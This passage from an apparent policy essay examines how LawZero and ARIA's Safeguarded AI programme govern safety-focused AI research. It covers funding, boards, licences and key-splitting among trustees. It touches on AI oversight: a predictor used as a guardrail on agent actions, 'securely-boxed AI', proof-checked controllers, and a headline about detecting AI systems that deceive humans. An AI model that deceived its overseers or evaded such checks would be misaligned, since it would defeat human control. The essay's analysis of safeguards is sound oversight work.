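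In September 2026, Canada and Germany agreed to provide up to $300 million to speed up work on Scientist AI (Fortin, 2026, *ALL IN 2026*). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts the launch donations at $40 million, roughly the Canadian equivalent of US$30 million. If Fortin's figure is also in Canadian dollars, the two governments may contribute up to seven and a half times as much as the first donors did, though LawZero can't yet count on the full amount.

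LawZero's funding makes it less dependent on any one foundation than MIRI was in 2020. Its nonprofit status can keep shareholders out, but that status does little to protect an organisation from governments that provide most of its budget. Verdict, a technology news site, reports instead that being a nonprofit should shield LawZero from both political and market pressure.

In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named its first board, chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. Another member is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. LawZero said the board and an advisory council are to oversee operations, keep it true to its mission, raise money and plan how to get computing power. The people responsible for getting a grant are therefore also the ones who would have to refuse a condition attached to it.

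LawZero's promises to put safety first and to develop AI as a "global public good" are statements of intent. Its nonprofit status does prevent it from paying out profits to owners, but a nonprofit can still sell services, license its models or set up a company, as OpenAI did. Under Canada's federal law for nonprofits, members can also change an organisation's stated purpose by a two-thirds vote. A team that wanted a stronger commitment could require an outside body's consent for any such change.

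LawZero's approach to publication is nearly the opposite of Ruthenis's. It has published its theory in detail and starts from open-source models. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that Bengio told The Guardian he wants to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to train a version at the scale of the strongest systems. If he persuades the labs, companies that build agents will have their own powerful Scientist AI, and LawZero's charter will not apply to them.

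### ARIA's conditions for a similar organisation

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to settle governance before the work began. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, for which Bengio served as scientific director, also uses world models, but human experts write them in mathematical form, along with a specification of what must not happen. An AI system then trains a controller, and another program checks a proof that the controller meets the specification within the model.

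In the heated room example, we can prove by hand that the policy "on below 20 degrees, otherwise off" meets the specification "never reach 21 degrees". If the room is below 20, one step of heating leaves it below 21. If it is at 20 or above, the next step cools it. So a room that starts below 21 degrees never reaches 21. The proof holds only while the world model is accurate, and a second heater would invalidate it.

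Unlike LawZero, ARIA wanted agents from the start. According to the grant-listing site fundsforNGOs, the programme's machine-learning part included training policies with safety guarantees over a limited period, plus backup policies in case of failure. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes using "securely-boxed AI" to train these control systems.

ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit for this work. Its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) made the money conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms" that would tie decisions to the good of humanity at large. Applicants had to describe their legal structure, security measures, sources of income and recruiting. ARIA also expected a diverse board whose key mission would cover the development, deployment and release of algorithms, models, code, products and API access.

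These conditions are more useful to a world-model team than a general promise of safety because they cover almost everything a team can withhold, including access to a running system, and require a plan for income before anyone needs the income. ARIA opened the competition for the main grant in June 2025. Up to five teams were to share £1 million to develop full proposals over three and a half months.

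ARIA then cancelled the machine-learning part "as part of a strategic pivot", according to its *Safeguarded AI*, so the governance conditions were never tested. The programme now aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems, and it funds teams that write security software with machine-checked proofs. The cancellation shows that a public funder can change direction within a couple of years, less time than Ruthenis expects to need just to build his model.

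### What legal commitments can prevent

| Precaution | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit form | Shareholders demanding a product or selling the organisation | Directors or staff who want an agent for other reasons |
| Conditions on public money | Weak security or forbidden uses while the grant lasts | Changes after the grant ends, or a funder that wants an agent itself |
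| Licence terms | Agent training by companies that need a lawful licence | Thieves, violators whom nobody notices, and the developer itself |
| Outside trustees with a veto | A release or conversion that managers want | Trustees who change their minds or lose their seats |

The nonprofit form and the trustees mainly guard against conversion by the team's own organisation. Public money can pay for better protection against theft, but it also gives a state a legal route to the model. American law, for example, gives the federal government a free licence to use inventions made with its research grants. A team could refuse such a clause but might then lose the grant.

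Like Google's terms for Genie, a licence that forbids agent training would deter large companies but be hard to enforce. LawZero would find one especially hard to write because it wants agent developers to use its predictor as a guardrail. The licence would have to let developers query the predictor to check an agent's action, but forbid them from using the answer to the same query to train the agent.

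Trustees can do more if they control something that the staff need. A team could encrypt the finished weights and divide the key among five trustees so that any three can unlock them. Nobody could then bypass the kind of majority vote discussed in the section on MIRI, although trustees who all hear the same news about a rival's progress may make the same mistake. The arrangement works best for weights in storage, because while researchers use the model, an unlocked copy must run on a machine, where an administrator or a thief could take it.

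A government can override all four precautions by law, and none of them slows an outsider who builds an equivalent predictor. LawZero's openness makes building one easier, since a company with enough computers could follow the published theory without accepting LawZero's licence or answering to its board.
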